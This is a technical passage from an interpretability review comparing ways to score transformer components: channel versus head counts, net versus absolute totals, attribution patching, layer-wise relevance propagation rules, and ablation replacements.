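In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin counts attention by channel because a channel, like a neuron, has the form of a single number multiplied by a fixed vector. The GPT-2-sized model has 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels. For each prediction, Oskin ranks all of them by their signed contribution to the predicted word's logit and counts how many it takes to reach 90 percent of the sum. Counting attention by head instead changes both how many components are needed and which ones they are.

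| Unit for attention | Components in the model | Needed for 90% | Attention's share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 46,080 | 53 | 27% |
| Head | 37,008 | 24 | 45% |

Both rows describe the same model and the same predictions. Attention's share measures how many of the listed components are attention components, rather than their contribution to the logit, so the lowest-ranked component on the list counts as much as the highest-ranked.

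A made-up case shows how grouping channels into heads can raise attention's share of the list. Suppose a head has 64 channels that contribute 0.1 each, 20 neurons contribute 0.5 each, and many weak neurons together subtract 10.4. The sum is 6, so the list must reach 90 percent of that, or 5.4. If channels are counted separately, the 11 strongest neurons are enough, and attention's share is zero. If the head is counted as one unit, it contributes 6.4 and is enough by itself, so attention's share is 100 percent. Without the negative neurons, grouping would lower attention's share from 71 percent to 6 percent.

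Channels have a further problem that neurons don't. One can rotate a head's value vectors and apply the reverse rotation to its output matrix without changing anything the model computes. For any given input, some rotation puts the head's whole contribution into one channel. The channels that wrote +4, −3 and +2 would then write 3, 0 and 0, and the absolute total would fall from 9 to 3. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the activation function acts on each one separately. Counting by channel therefore makes attention and feed-forward networks comparable only in form, since the division into channels, unlike the division into neurons, is partly an accident of training.

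### Net, positive or absolute

"Ninety percent" also needs a total. If $\kappa_u$ is the contribution of component $u$, there are three candidates:

$$\text{net} = \sum_u \kappa_u, \qquad \text{positive} = \sum_u \max(\kappa_u, 0), \qquad \text{absolute} = \sum_u |\kappa_u|$$

Oskin compared them on 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3.

| Total | Components needed for 90% (median) | Share of all components |
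|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute | 23,971 | 52% |

The counts differ so much because most contributions cancel. In this model, the negative contributions typically add up to about 20 times the net. If the net is 1, the positive contributions total about 21, so the three lists have to reach 0.9, 18.9 and 36.9.

The choice of total can also reverse a comparison between models, as it does for the last two rows here.

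| Model | Needed for 90% of the net | Needed for 90% of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 81 | 21,390 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 |

Oskin argues for the net total because it is what the components add to the logit. Another advantage is that regrouping never changes it. The head in the first example contributes 3 to the net total however it is divided, but its absolute total can be 3 or 9. The net count also depends little on the threshold. In the five models Oskin checked, reaching 99 percent took only 16 to 25 percent more components than reaching 90 percent.

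The main objection to the net count is that it leaves out large contributions that may matter. Oskin tested whether the negative ones oppose a particular word, using 100 pairs of positions per model where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. If some components specifically oppose a word, its negative contributions should be unusually large at the position where the model predicted the other word. Oskin found that they were not unusually large. In the GPT-2-sized model, the ratio of negative to positive contributions was 0.96 for the word predicted only at the other position, 0.97 for another word among the model's top 50 and 1.02 for a random word. Oskin concludes that the opposing contributions are a side effect of moving and organizing information in the residual stream.

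That is good evidence that most of the negative total isn't about the word in question. But these are medians over ordinary text, so they can't rule out that a few components suppress particular words. Oskin cites work by McDougall and colleagues on attention heads that suppress a word the model is about to copy. A count that stops at 90 percent of the net would never list such a head, even if the head had lowered the model's confidence from 90 percent to 60.

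Contributions that cancel can also matter because they are so large. If the negative contributions total 20 and the net is 1, a 5 percent fall in the negative ones doubles the net. In this model, about three quarters of the mass on each side is a constant amount that each component writes at every position, so it can't vary from prompt to prompt, but the remaining quarter is still several times the net.

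The net count is also somewhat arbitrary in which components it keeps. If three components contribute 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 and two others contribute −1 each, the net is 1.03, and the first component alone supplies 99 percent of it. The count then drops the other two positive components as if the negative ones had cancelled them and not the first, but nothing in the sum supports that pairing. The 53 components are the largest positive contributors, and their contributions add up to 90 percent of the net, but that doesn't mean the other 46,027 are responsible for only 10 percent.

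Finally, shares of a net total become unstable when the total is close to zero. With contributions of 10 and −9.9, the shares are 10,000 percent and −9,900 percent. In one of Oskin's five successful training runs, four attention channels wrote very large constants at every position, and the count fell to one or two components. The net was negative for 39 percent of the paired positions. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count returned to 94. The problem is worse for methods that divide credit again at every layer. Chen and colleagues, who trace credit backward through the whole model, found that dividing by the plain net made their ranking no better than chance. They therefore keep the divisor from falling below a fixed fraction of the absolute total, so the credits no longer add up exactly.

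The net total is the right one for determining which components supplied the logit, unless it is close to zero. It should be reported with the positive and negative sums, which show how much the contributions cancel. The absolute total is the hardest to defend for comparing attention with feed-forward networks, because rotating a head's channels changes it.

### Shares of a layer

Many scores are shares of a layer, and layers differ in how much they write. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) try to correct for this. They study a DeBERTa model that classifies prompts as harmless or as attacks on a language model, and score head $h$ of layer $k$ as

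$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

$\Delta_{k,h}$ is what the head adds to the difference between the two classes' logits, leaving out normalization. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, calculated with ALTI's proximity rule. The layer's weight, $\alpha_k$, is how much the layer's attention output changes the residual stream, divided by the total over all layers.

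This score counts size twice, because a longer output raises both $\Delta$ and $C$. If we split a head into two identical halves, each half has half the projection and half the share, so it scores a quarter as much as the whole head, and the two together score half as much. The score therefore depends on the unit even though the halves' outputs don't cancel. The layer weights also add to 1 over the attention layers alone, so the score can't be used to compare a head with a feed-forward network.

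Bouger and colleagues tested the score by removing the six heads it ranked highest. For heads that matter in detecting attacks, this lowered the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for heads chosen by $\Delta$ alone. For heads that matter in recognizing harmless prompts, removing those chosen by $\Delta$ alone lowered F1 more, by 0.015 compared with 0.009, so the extra factors don't clearly improve the ranking.

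Another weakness of the layer weight is that, in pre-norm models, it compares each layer's output with a residual stream that grows with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured this growth over a range of layers in three models.

| Model | Growth over the range | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | 33% |

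An output that is 5 percent as long as the stream at the end of the range in GPT-2 small is therefore 4.3 times as long as a 5 percent output at the start. (DeBERTa, like BERT, is post-norm, so its stream doesn't grow in this way.)

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason for the growth. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the squared length of the sum is $L$ on average. To have as large an effect as all the previous layers combined, a new layer must write a vector about $\sqrt{L}$ long, which is 10 after 100 layers. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the matrices that write into the stream grow at a similar rate to the stream itself.

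Share and length are both valid measures. In a pre-norm model, the next component divides the stream by its current size before reading it, so the share indicates how much an output changes what that component receives. At the end, the model divides all outputs by the same number, so an output's direct contribution to a word depends on its actual length in that word's direction. An early head can have a large share but a small direct contribution, so anyone ranking heads from different layers has to specify which of the two they use.

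Lengths are even harder to compare between models. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a design that controls what each layer adds to the residual stream. For one configuration, it reports a stream about 120 times shorter than the ordinary design's.

### Positions and prompts

A component has a separate score at every position of every prompt, and researchers usually combine these scores into one. If component A scores 1 at each of 100 positions and component B scores 30 at one position and 0 elsewhere, A ranks higher by sum (100 to 30), but B ranks higher by maximum (30 to 1). Within a single text, the average ranks components in the same order as the sum. Across texts of different lengths, the sum gives more weight to longer texts.

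Signed scores can also cancel when averaged. Bouger and colleagues avoid this by averaging positive and negative scores separately. As a result, head 6 of the last layer ranks first in both directions for correctly recognized harmless prompts, with averages of 0.06 toward "attack" and −0.04 toward "harmless". A plain average would fall between these values, depending on how many prompts were on each side, and might have made the head look unimportant.

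The choice of summary can also affect one kind of component more than another. To find which tokens drive a neuron, Oskin either averaged the neuron's activation over many texts or ranked the tokens within each text and averaged the ranks. Switching from averages to ranks lowered the agreement between the neurons' weights and their behavior by 17.8 percentage points in the ordinary model but by only 1.7 points in a model with a different type of neuron, so the second model's advantage depended partly on how the activations were summarized.

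Sometimes different components need different summaries. Chen and colleagues score how strongly one component influences another that reads from it. If the receiving component is an attention head, they take the standard deviation of the influence over positions, because adding the same amount to every position's score leaves the softmax unchanged. If it is a feed-forward network, they take the length of the vector of influences on its neurons. These two numbers are on different scales. An influence of 5 on each of three positions has a standard deviation of 0, while an influence of 5 on each of three neurons has a length of 8.7. The length also grows with the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues validated the scores separately for the two kinds of receiving component and within layers. The scores agreed well with removal tests there, which supports rankings within each group but not comparisons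 between groups.

### The size of a circuit

Researchers often use component scores to select a circuit, a small part of the model that can perform a task by itself. Comparing circuits requires a measure of size that works for heads, feed-forward networks and the connections between them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures size by counting connections. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, and including one entry of its output vector counts as $1/d$ of that, where $d$ is the length of the vector.

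Under this rule, a component's size depends on its position. In a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer and one connection for each pair of components, a head in the first layer has 145 outgoing connections, while the last layer's feed-forward network has one, to the output. A head and the feed-forward network in the same layer count as almost equal, although in GPT-2 small the feed-forward network has 24 times as many parameters as the head.

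For a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a model $\mathcal{N}$, the benchmark calculates

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's output replaced by its value on a contrasting prompt. Mueller and colleagues then derive two scores from $f$, averaged over circuit sizes from 0 to 100 percent of the connections. One is the average of $f$ itself, and higher is better. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, and lower is better. If a circuit omits a head that works against the right answer, $f$ might rise to 1.2. The first score rewards this, while the second counts it as an error of 0.2. Mueller and colleagues consider both legitimate, the first for finding what helps the model and the second for explaining everything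 it does. The choice resembles the one between counting only positive contributions and counting negative ones too.

Methods that select whole components did much worse than methods that select connections. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, the average distance for GPT-2 was 0.27 when one method selected components and 0.03 when a version of it selected connections. Mueller and colleagues think the likely reason is that each selected component counts as many connections. If so, the gap partly reflects the counting rule and is weak evidence that scores for components are less accurate. Averaging over circuit sizes also affects the scores, because half of the average comes from circuits with more than 50 percent of the connections, which are not small parts of the model.

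The result also depends on how one selects a circuit from a given set of scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, obtained more faithful circuits by keeping connections whose scores were consistent across resampled sets of prompts, and by reserving part of the circuit for connections with strong positive scores.

### What a comparable number has to state

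*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that together explain 80 percent of the effect on the final logit. A threshold like this identifies a definite set only if we also specify the unit and the total. For Oskin's count of 53, a full statement would contain the following.

| What to state | Oskin's count |
|---|---|
| Unit | single neurons and attention channels, 46,080 in all |
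| Quantity | direct contribution to the predicted word's logit, relative to the average word, with the final divisor held fixed |
| Total | net sum over these components, without the embeddings |
| Threshold | 90 percent |
| Predictions | 115, each with a probability of at least 0.3 |
| Summary | median over predictions |

The minimum probability belongs in the table because confident predictions need fewer components. Two models measured at different confidence levels could differ for that reason alone.

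If researchers publish the signed contribution of every channel and neuron for each prediction, readers can later add the channels up into heads or switch from the net to the absolute total. They can't work out a head's net contribution from absolute values alone, because channels with absolute values of 4, 3 and 2 could add up to as little as −9 or as much as 9.

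## Do gradients and relevance rules give every component a comparable score?

Direct contributions leave out a component's effects through later layers. Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation include these effects by working backward from the output, so every head and neuron gets its score from one calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the parts of each layer according to fixed rules.

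### Gradients as estimated swaps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in an activation. If $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the difference between two logits, and $a$ is what a component wrote, gradient times activation is

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This estimates how far $m$ would fall if the component wrote zero, assuming that the rest of the model responds in a straight line. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the zero with the activation $a'$ that the component has on a second prompt, which usually differs from the first in one detail:

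$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The exact alternative, activation patching, swaps in $a'$ and runs the model again for every component. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Nanda estimated that it takes about 30,000 times less computation than activation patching when applied to every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

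Gradients correct some of the errors of direct scores. Suppose again that an early head adds 2 to a logit and later heads respond by subtracting 1.8. If that response is proportional to the early head's output, the early head's gradient score is 0.2, which is its real effect. Gradients also credit components that write at earlier positions, which direct scores leave out.

But the later heads keep their own score of −1.8. The scores now add up to −1.6, although the heads together added 0.2 to the logit. Nanda points out that attribution scores add up within a layer but not across layers. The score of an attention block is the sum of its heads' scores, and a feed-forward network's is the sum of its neurons'. The scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added, because the first may already include part of the second. In GPT-2, even the scores of the attention block and the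 feed-forward network in the same layer can't be added, because the block's output is part of the network's input.

### Saturated attention

The straight-line assumption fails badly for the softmax. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's raw score is 8 higher than the second's, which gives the first an attention weight of 0.9997. On the other prompt, the first token has a different key and its raw score is 2 lower than the second's, so its weight is 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at the starting point is 0.00034, so the gradient predicts a change of −10 × 0.00034, or −0.0034, which is about 260 times too small.

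This error affects queries and keys, which come before the softmax, but not values and head outputs, which come after it. A ranking that contains all four will therefore tend to put important queries and keys too low. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found this in Pythia 12B with a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Many activations had a large effect when swapped but a low estimated rank, and most of these were keys and queries whose swap changed the attention weights a lot.

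The correction recalculates the softmax exactly for each new query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it caught most of the activations that had been missed in that test.

A neuron's score also depends on where it is measured. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input rises from −1 to 2. The score at the input is zero, because the ReLU's slope at −1 is zero. The output rises from 0 to 2, and a score measured there counts the whole rise. An exact swap has the same effect in both places. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons at the output for this reason.

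They also found that the estimate can fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, wherever the component sits. If a component's direct effect is 1 and its effect through later layers is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A 5 percent error in the second number, making it −0.9975, reduces the estimate to 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Their remedy repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Since each pass omits a different route, the two effects are less likely to cancel in every pass. The method with both corrections is called AtP\*. Averaging absolute values also removes the additivity within a layer, because two neurons with scores of 1 and −1 now count as 2 instead of 0.

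The tests are less helpful for comparing different types of components than they look. Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and attribution patching found the most important activations with less compute than every alternative they tried. But they tested attention and neurons separately because they expected the effects to differ in size. They also judged only the order of the estimates, so the results give little evidence that a score of 2 means twice the effect of a score of 1. Over a set of prompts, they recommend the softmax correction for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are unsure whether gradients work at all for whole layers, where a swap is a much bigger change.

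### Normalization and a surprising result

In the earlier case, one component writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the word's logit after normalization is 0.6. The gradient of the logit at their sum, (3, 4), is (0.128, −0.096).

| Component wrote | Gradient times activation | The same, with the divisor frozen | Fall in the logit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
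| Sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The gradient comes close to the second component's real effect, which the frozen score misses entirely. But the gradient scores add up to zero for any set of components. Making the final vector 1 percent longer changes nothing after normalization, so the gradient along that vector is zero. Making the scores add up to the logit requires freezing the divisor, which removes some effects from the scores.

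Normalization also makes the gradient less accurate for large changes. Replacing the whole vector (3, 4) with (5, 0) raises the logit by 0.4, but the gradient predicts 0.64. For a step one tenth as long, the prediction is off by less than 1 percent. This fits Nanda's experience that attribution patching works decently for head outputs and badly for the residual stream.

Normalization was therefore a plausible cause of the error, and Baroni and colleagues tested this with their version of GPT-2 Small that has no normalization. On 480 prompts that require the model to complete a sentence with the right name, they swapped the residual stream before each layer and compared the estimated effects with the exact ones. Removing normalization did not make the estimates more accurate than in their control model, which had the same extra training. The improvement averaged −0.026 across layers (a slight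 increase in error), with a standard deviation of 0.082. With 12 layers, this average is about one standard error from zero.

The same change had removed the error in direct scores, which involve no other nonlinear step. Attribution patching also has to pass through every later softmax and activation function, and Baroni and colleagues also conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause its error. They tested only one task and only the residual stream, so normalization could still matter for the scores of single heads or neurons.

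### Relevance propagation and its rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation started in 2015 as a way to score the pixels of an image. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads in translation models. It works backward from the output $f(x)$, which it calls relevance, and at every layer divides the relevance $R_j$ of each number among the numbers $i$ that produced it. The guiding principle is conservation:

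$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x)$$

For a linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If inputs of 3 and 1 add up to 4 and the result has a relevance of 8, the inputs get 6 and 2. (In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero.) Residual connections are sums, so the same rule divides relevance between a component's output and the vector it is added to.

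According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), relevance passes unchanged from an activation function's output to its input. The paper adds that early versions of the relevance rules for transformers skipped this step and passed no relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Comparing heads with neurons in those versions would therefore have been meaningless.

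Attention and normalization need their own rules. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified them as the main reasons plain gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. It treats the divisor in normalization as a constant. It does the same with the attention weights $\alpha_j$, so the values $v_j$ get all the relevance of the head's output $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, and the queries and keys get none. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

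Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights:

$$R^{v}_j = R^{\alpha}_j = \frac{\alpha_j v_j}{2\,o}\, R_o$$

The weights' half then passes through the softmax to the raw scores $z_j$, and from there in equal parts to the query and the key:

$$R^{z}_j = z_j \Big( R^{\alpha}_j - \alpha_j \sum_k R^{\alpha}_k \Big)$$

Gradients and relevance rules are closely related. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes relevance as the input times a modified gradient, $R = x \odot \tilde{\nabla} f$. Apart from small constants, this modified gradient differs from the ordinary one only at the nonlinear steps.

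| Step | Gradient times activation | Relevance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, residual connection | derivative | the same |
| Activation function $g(s)$ | slope $g'(s)$ | ratio $g(s)/s$ |
| Normalization | derivative, including the divisor | divisor held constant |
| Weights times values | full derivative for both | values only (CP-LRP), or half for each (AttnLRP) |
| Softmax | derivative | none (CP-LRP), or the same derivative (AttnLRP) |

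When an attention head is saturated, with one attention weight nearly 1, the bracket in the softmax rule is nearly zero, so the queries and keys receive almost no relevance. AttnLRP can therefore miss their importance, the same problem Kramár and colleagues found in attribution patching.

The softmax rule also loses relevance. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to values of 5 and 2.5, so its output is 4, and suppose the output's relevance is also 4. The two values receive relevance of 1.5 and 0.5, and so do the two weights. Raw scores of 0.405 and 0 would produce these weights. The rule passes 0.12 to the first score and nothing to the second, so 1.88 of the weights' 2 units are lost. Adding 10 to both raw scores, as a bias in the keys can do, leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but it changes the scores' relevance to 3.12 and −3.00. The rule can therefore assign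 very different credit to the same token's key in two models that compute the same thing.

### Dividing a product

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's result depends on the order of multiplication. In its example, attention has no softmax, and the output is the product of one query of 2, one key of 3 and one value of 4, which is 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If the model multiplies the query and the key first, the value gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies the key and the value first, the query gets 12.

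The other methods can join the same comparison. Chen and colleagues send a third of the credit along each of the three routes.

| Method | Query (2) | Key (3) | Value (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, query × key first | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, key × value first | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal thirds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times activation | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
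| Removal (set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The first four rows all conserve the total, but the value's share ranges from a quarter of it to all of it. Conservation guarantees that the scores at one depth of the model add up to the output. This lets us add the scores of heads to get a block's score, or say that a layer's parts together supplied the output. But it doesn't determine how to divide a number that several parts produced jointly. Here, conserved scores can't all match removal scores, because removing any one part loses all 24 units, so the removal scores add up to more than the total.

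CP-LRP gives full credit to a component that supplies a later head's values but none to one that supplies only its query, even if the head would attend to the wrong token without it. The relative importance of the two components therefore depends on the rule. Conservation also doesn't make scores from different layers additive, because relevance that passes through a late head can appear again in the score of the early head that fed it.

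### Which rule matches the model better?

A study by You and colleagues first checked that the order of multiplication affects scores in a trained model. It used two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, which had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing pixels, so giving equivalent models the same scores is not enough either.

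They then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP in BERT-base, using movie reviews from two datasets. One measure was the correlation between a word's score and the change in the output when only that word is removed. For the other, they removed words one after another and measured the gap between the results of removing the lowest-scoring words first and the highest-scoring words first. Higher is better for both measures.

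| Rule | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, whose texts are shorter, each rule does better on one measure. Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral and other models, so which rule does better may also depend on the model.

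The best rule also depends on the layer. When You and colleagues switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in one layer at a time, the correlation with removal improved most in some of the middle and later layers. In earlier layers, following the attention weights can work better. A researcher could pick the best rule for each layer, but a difference between the scores of an early and a late component might then come from the change of rule.

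Chen and colleagues show that AttnLRP and CP-LRP can assign different amounts of credit to the same word. Given the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Alice". They measured how much credit the second "Bob" gets for predicting "Bob" instead. It got 2.1 percent of the prompt's total positive credit with AttnLRP and 26.2 percent with CP-LRP. Earlier work on this circuit had found that the second "Bob" activates heads that suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of later heads. CP-LRP doesn't trace credit through queries, which would explain why its score reflects mostly copying and little suppression.

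Yet both rules passed a test on 300 ordinary sentences. Removing words in the order of their scores lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them in the reverse order in 99 percent of sentences for AttnLRP and 91 percent for CP-LRP, against 49 percent for a random order. Because the two rules both pass this test but differ by a factor of 12 on one word, the test can't establish that either rule's division is right.

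### Position

Models need information about each word's position, which GPT-2 provides by adding a position vector to each word's vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing relevance rules for transformers ignore position entirely, which breaks conservation and loses a distinct type of relevance tied to structure and order.

Suppose an entry of the input is 4, with 3 coming from the word and 1 from its position, and the entry's relevance is 8. The linear rule assigns 6 to the word and 2 to the position. If a method reports only the word's 6, its scores no longer sum to the total relevance. Assigning all 8 to the word preserves the total but credits the word for information about its place in the sentence.

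The Llama models have no position vector that could receive a relevance score. They rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so position acts only through the attention weights. CP-LRP treats those weights as constants, so it cannot assign any relevance to position.

### Heads and neurons in one ranking

Most of this evidence concerns words, but *Layer-wise Target Propagation* provides more direct evidence about components. The method starts with the output matrix's vector for the predicted word and carries it backward through the model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector carried back to its layer. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all heads and neurons. On a set of questions about short passages, this took 129 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

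The vector passes back through two kinds of products: attention weights times values, and one branch of a gated feed-forward network times the other. For each product, the method gives every route a weight, and the weights sum to 1. By default, the values get 0.5 and the query and key get 0.25 each, while the gate and the signal it multiplies get 0.5 each.

Changing these weights shows how little conservation constrains the scores. The next table shows results for different signal weights, with the remaining weight going to the gate. Each figure is how quickly the model's confidence returns when the top-ranked parts are restored first, minus how much confidence remains when those parts are removed first, so higher is better.

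| What the method ranks | Signal 0 | Signal 0.2 | Signal 0.5 | Signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons, name completion | 144.4 | 148.6 | 87.7 | 45.0 |
| Words, movie reviews | 32.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 26.2 |

Each column satisfies the same condition on the weights. But the default is far from the best setting for ranking components, although it is close to the best for ranking words. (Figures can exceed 100 because restoring only the helpful parts can make the model more confident than it originally was.)

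The scores don't sum exactly to the logit either, because the method uses the same kind of softmax approximation as AttnLRP. The paper reports a loss of about 2.3 percent per layer, which would compound to a loss of about half over 32 layers. At the input, the normalized gap between the sum of the scores and the logit was 0.73. For gradient times activation it was 1.01, about what one would expect from scores that nearly cancel.

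The scores agree well with exact patching for the heads that matter most. Across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 name-completion prompts, the correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 70 percent of their heads. Among the heads with a clear effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always matched. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

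The paper's removal tests go further and rank heads and neurons together. The table uses the same measure as before, with the default weights.

| Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Qwen3-4B, names | Qwen2.5-32B, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | 123.5 | 86.9 | 54.9 | 126.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 | 32.3 | 54.1 |
| Heads only, by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 76.4 |
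| Neurons only, by size of activation | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 27.6 |

The new method beats attribution patching in all four columns, though attribution patching recovered more of the model's confidence in GPT-2 Large. The tests may put attribution patching at a disadvantage because they set components to zero, while attribution patching is designed to estimate the effect of a swap with another prompt.

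On name completion, in the third row, simply ranking heads by activation size does better than the full method in two of the three models. The paper attributes the Llama result partly to using logits as the target, which hides components that help by suppressing competing words, and partly to approximation errors. It also notes that the method raises the right name's probability above 140 percent of its original value with only about 0.001 percent of the components, so its top choices are good. The method's low score comes from further down the ranking, where components that work against the answer are added back.

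Restoring neurons alone recovered no more of Llama's confidence than restoring random components. A ranking can therefore do well on this measure by placing the right heads near the top, even if it places neurons wrongly relative to heads. The comparison with exact patching included only heads, so it doesn't show whether a head and a neuron with the same score have the same effect.

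## Do the scores agree with what happens when a component is removed?

Removing a component, which researchers call ablation, seems like a neutral way to settle disagreements between scoring methods. One can remove an attention head, a neuron or a whole feed-forward network, run the model again and measure the same output each time. The results share a unit and a zero point, whatever the component does internally. Many researchers treat ablation as the standard that scores that take less compute should match.

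To remove a component from a transformer, an experimenter has to choose a vector to replace its output, and that vector then affects what the later layers compute.

### What takes the component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual ways to replace a component's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly drawn prompt. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a paired prompt, as activation patching usually does.

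Suppose the correct answer is "Mary" on half of all prompts and "Paul" on the other half. An attention head copies the correct name, adding 2 to its logit. A feed-forward network adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" on every prompt. The table shows how much the logit of "Mary" falls relative to that of "Paul" on a "Mary" prompt when we remove each component, ignoring normalization and any changes in later layers.

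| Replacement | Head | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2 | 3 |
| Average output | 2 | 0 |
| Output on a random prompt | 0 or 4 | 0 |
| Output on a paired "Paul" prompt | 4 | 0 |

The feed-forward network is the more important component when outputs are replaced with zeros, but it is irrelevant when they are replaced with outputs from a paired prompt. Both results are correct because zero ablation tests the effect of removing everything a component writes, including constants, while the other replacements test the effect of removing only what is specific to the prompt. The difference matters because real components write large constants.

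Zero ablation is also harsher for larger blocks than for many neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever it is off, so zeroing it leaves the model in a state that occurs in normal operation. An attention head has no such off state, and its output comes close to zero mainly when it attends to a sink token with a small value vector. A whole feed-forward network adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons, so its total is hardly ever zero.

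Replacing a component's output with its average distorts attention heads more than sparse neurons. If a head writes (2, 0) on half of the prompts and (0, 2) on the rest, its average is (1, 1), which is shorter than either real output and blends the two. A neuron that outputs 5 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the others has an average of 0.05, close to its usual output. Replacing an output with one resampled from another text keeps its length realistic but brings in content from that text. For a feed-forward network, much of that content may concern the other text's token at that position, and so contradict the rest of the residual stream.

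Normalization layers can't be tested by removal, because zeroing the output of the final one would erase the differences between all the words' logits. Researchers can only hold the divisor constant, as Heimersheim and Baroni and colleagues did, which is a different kind of intervention from removing a head.

### Optimal ablation

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do damage in two ways. Deletion means that the model loses the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing means that the replacement adds false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or enter a state they never met in training. Only deletion should count toward a component's importance. Their method, optimal ablation, reduces spoofing by using the constant vector that does the least damage:

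$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_A(x, a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Gradient descent, starting from the average output, is used to find $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better than the best of them. Any additional damage from zeros, averages or random outputs must therefore come from spoofing.

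The additional damage is large. Li and Janson removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time from GPT-2 Small, on prompts where the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

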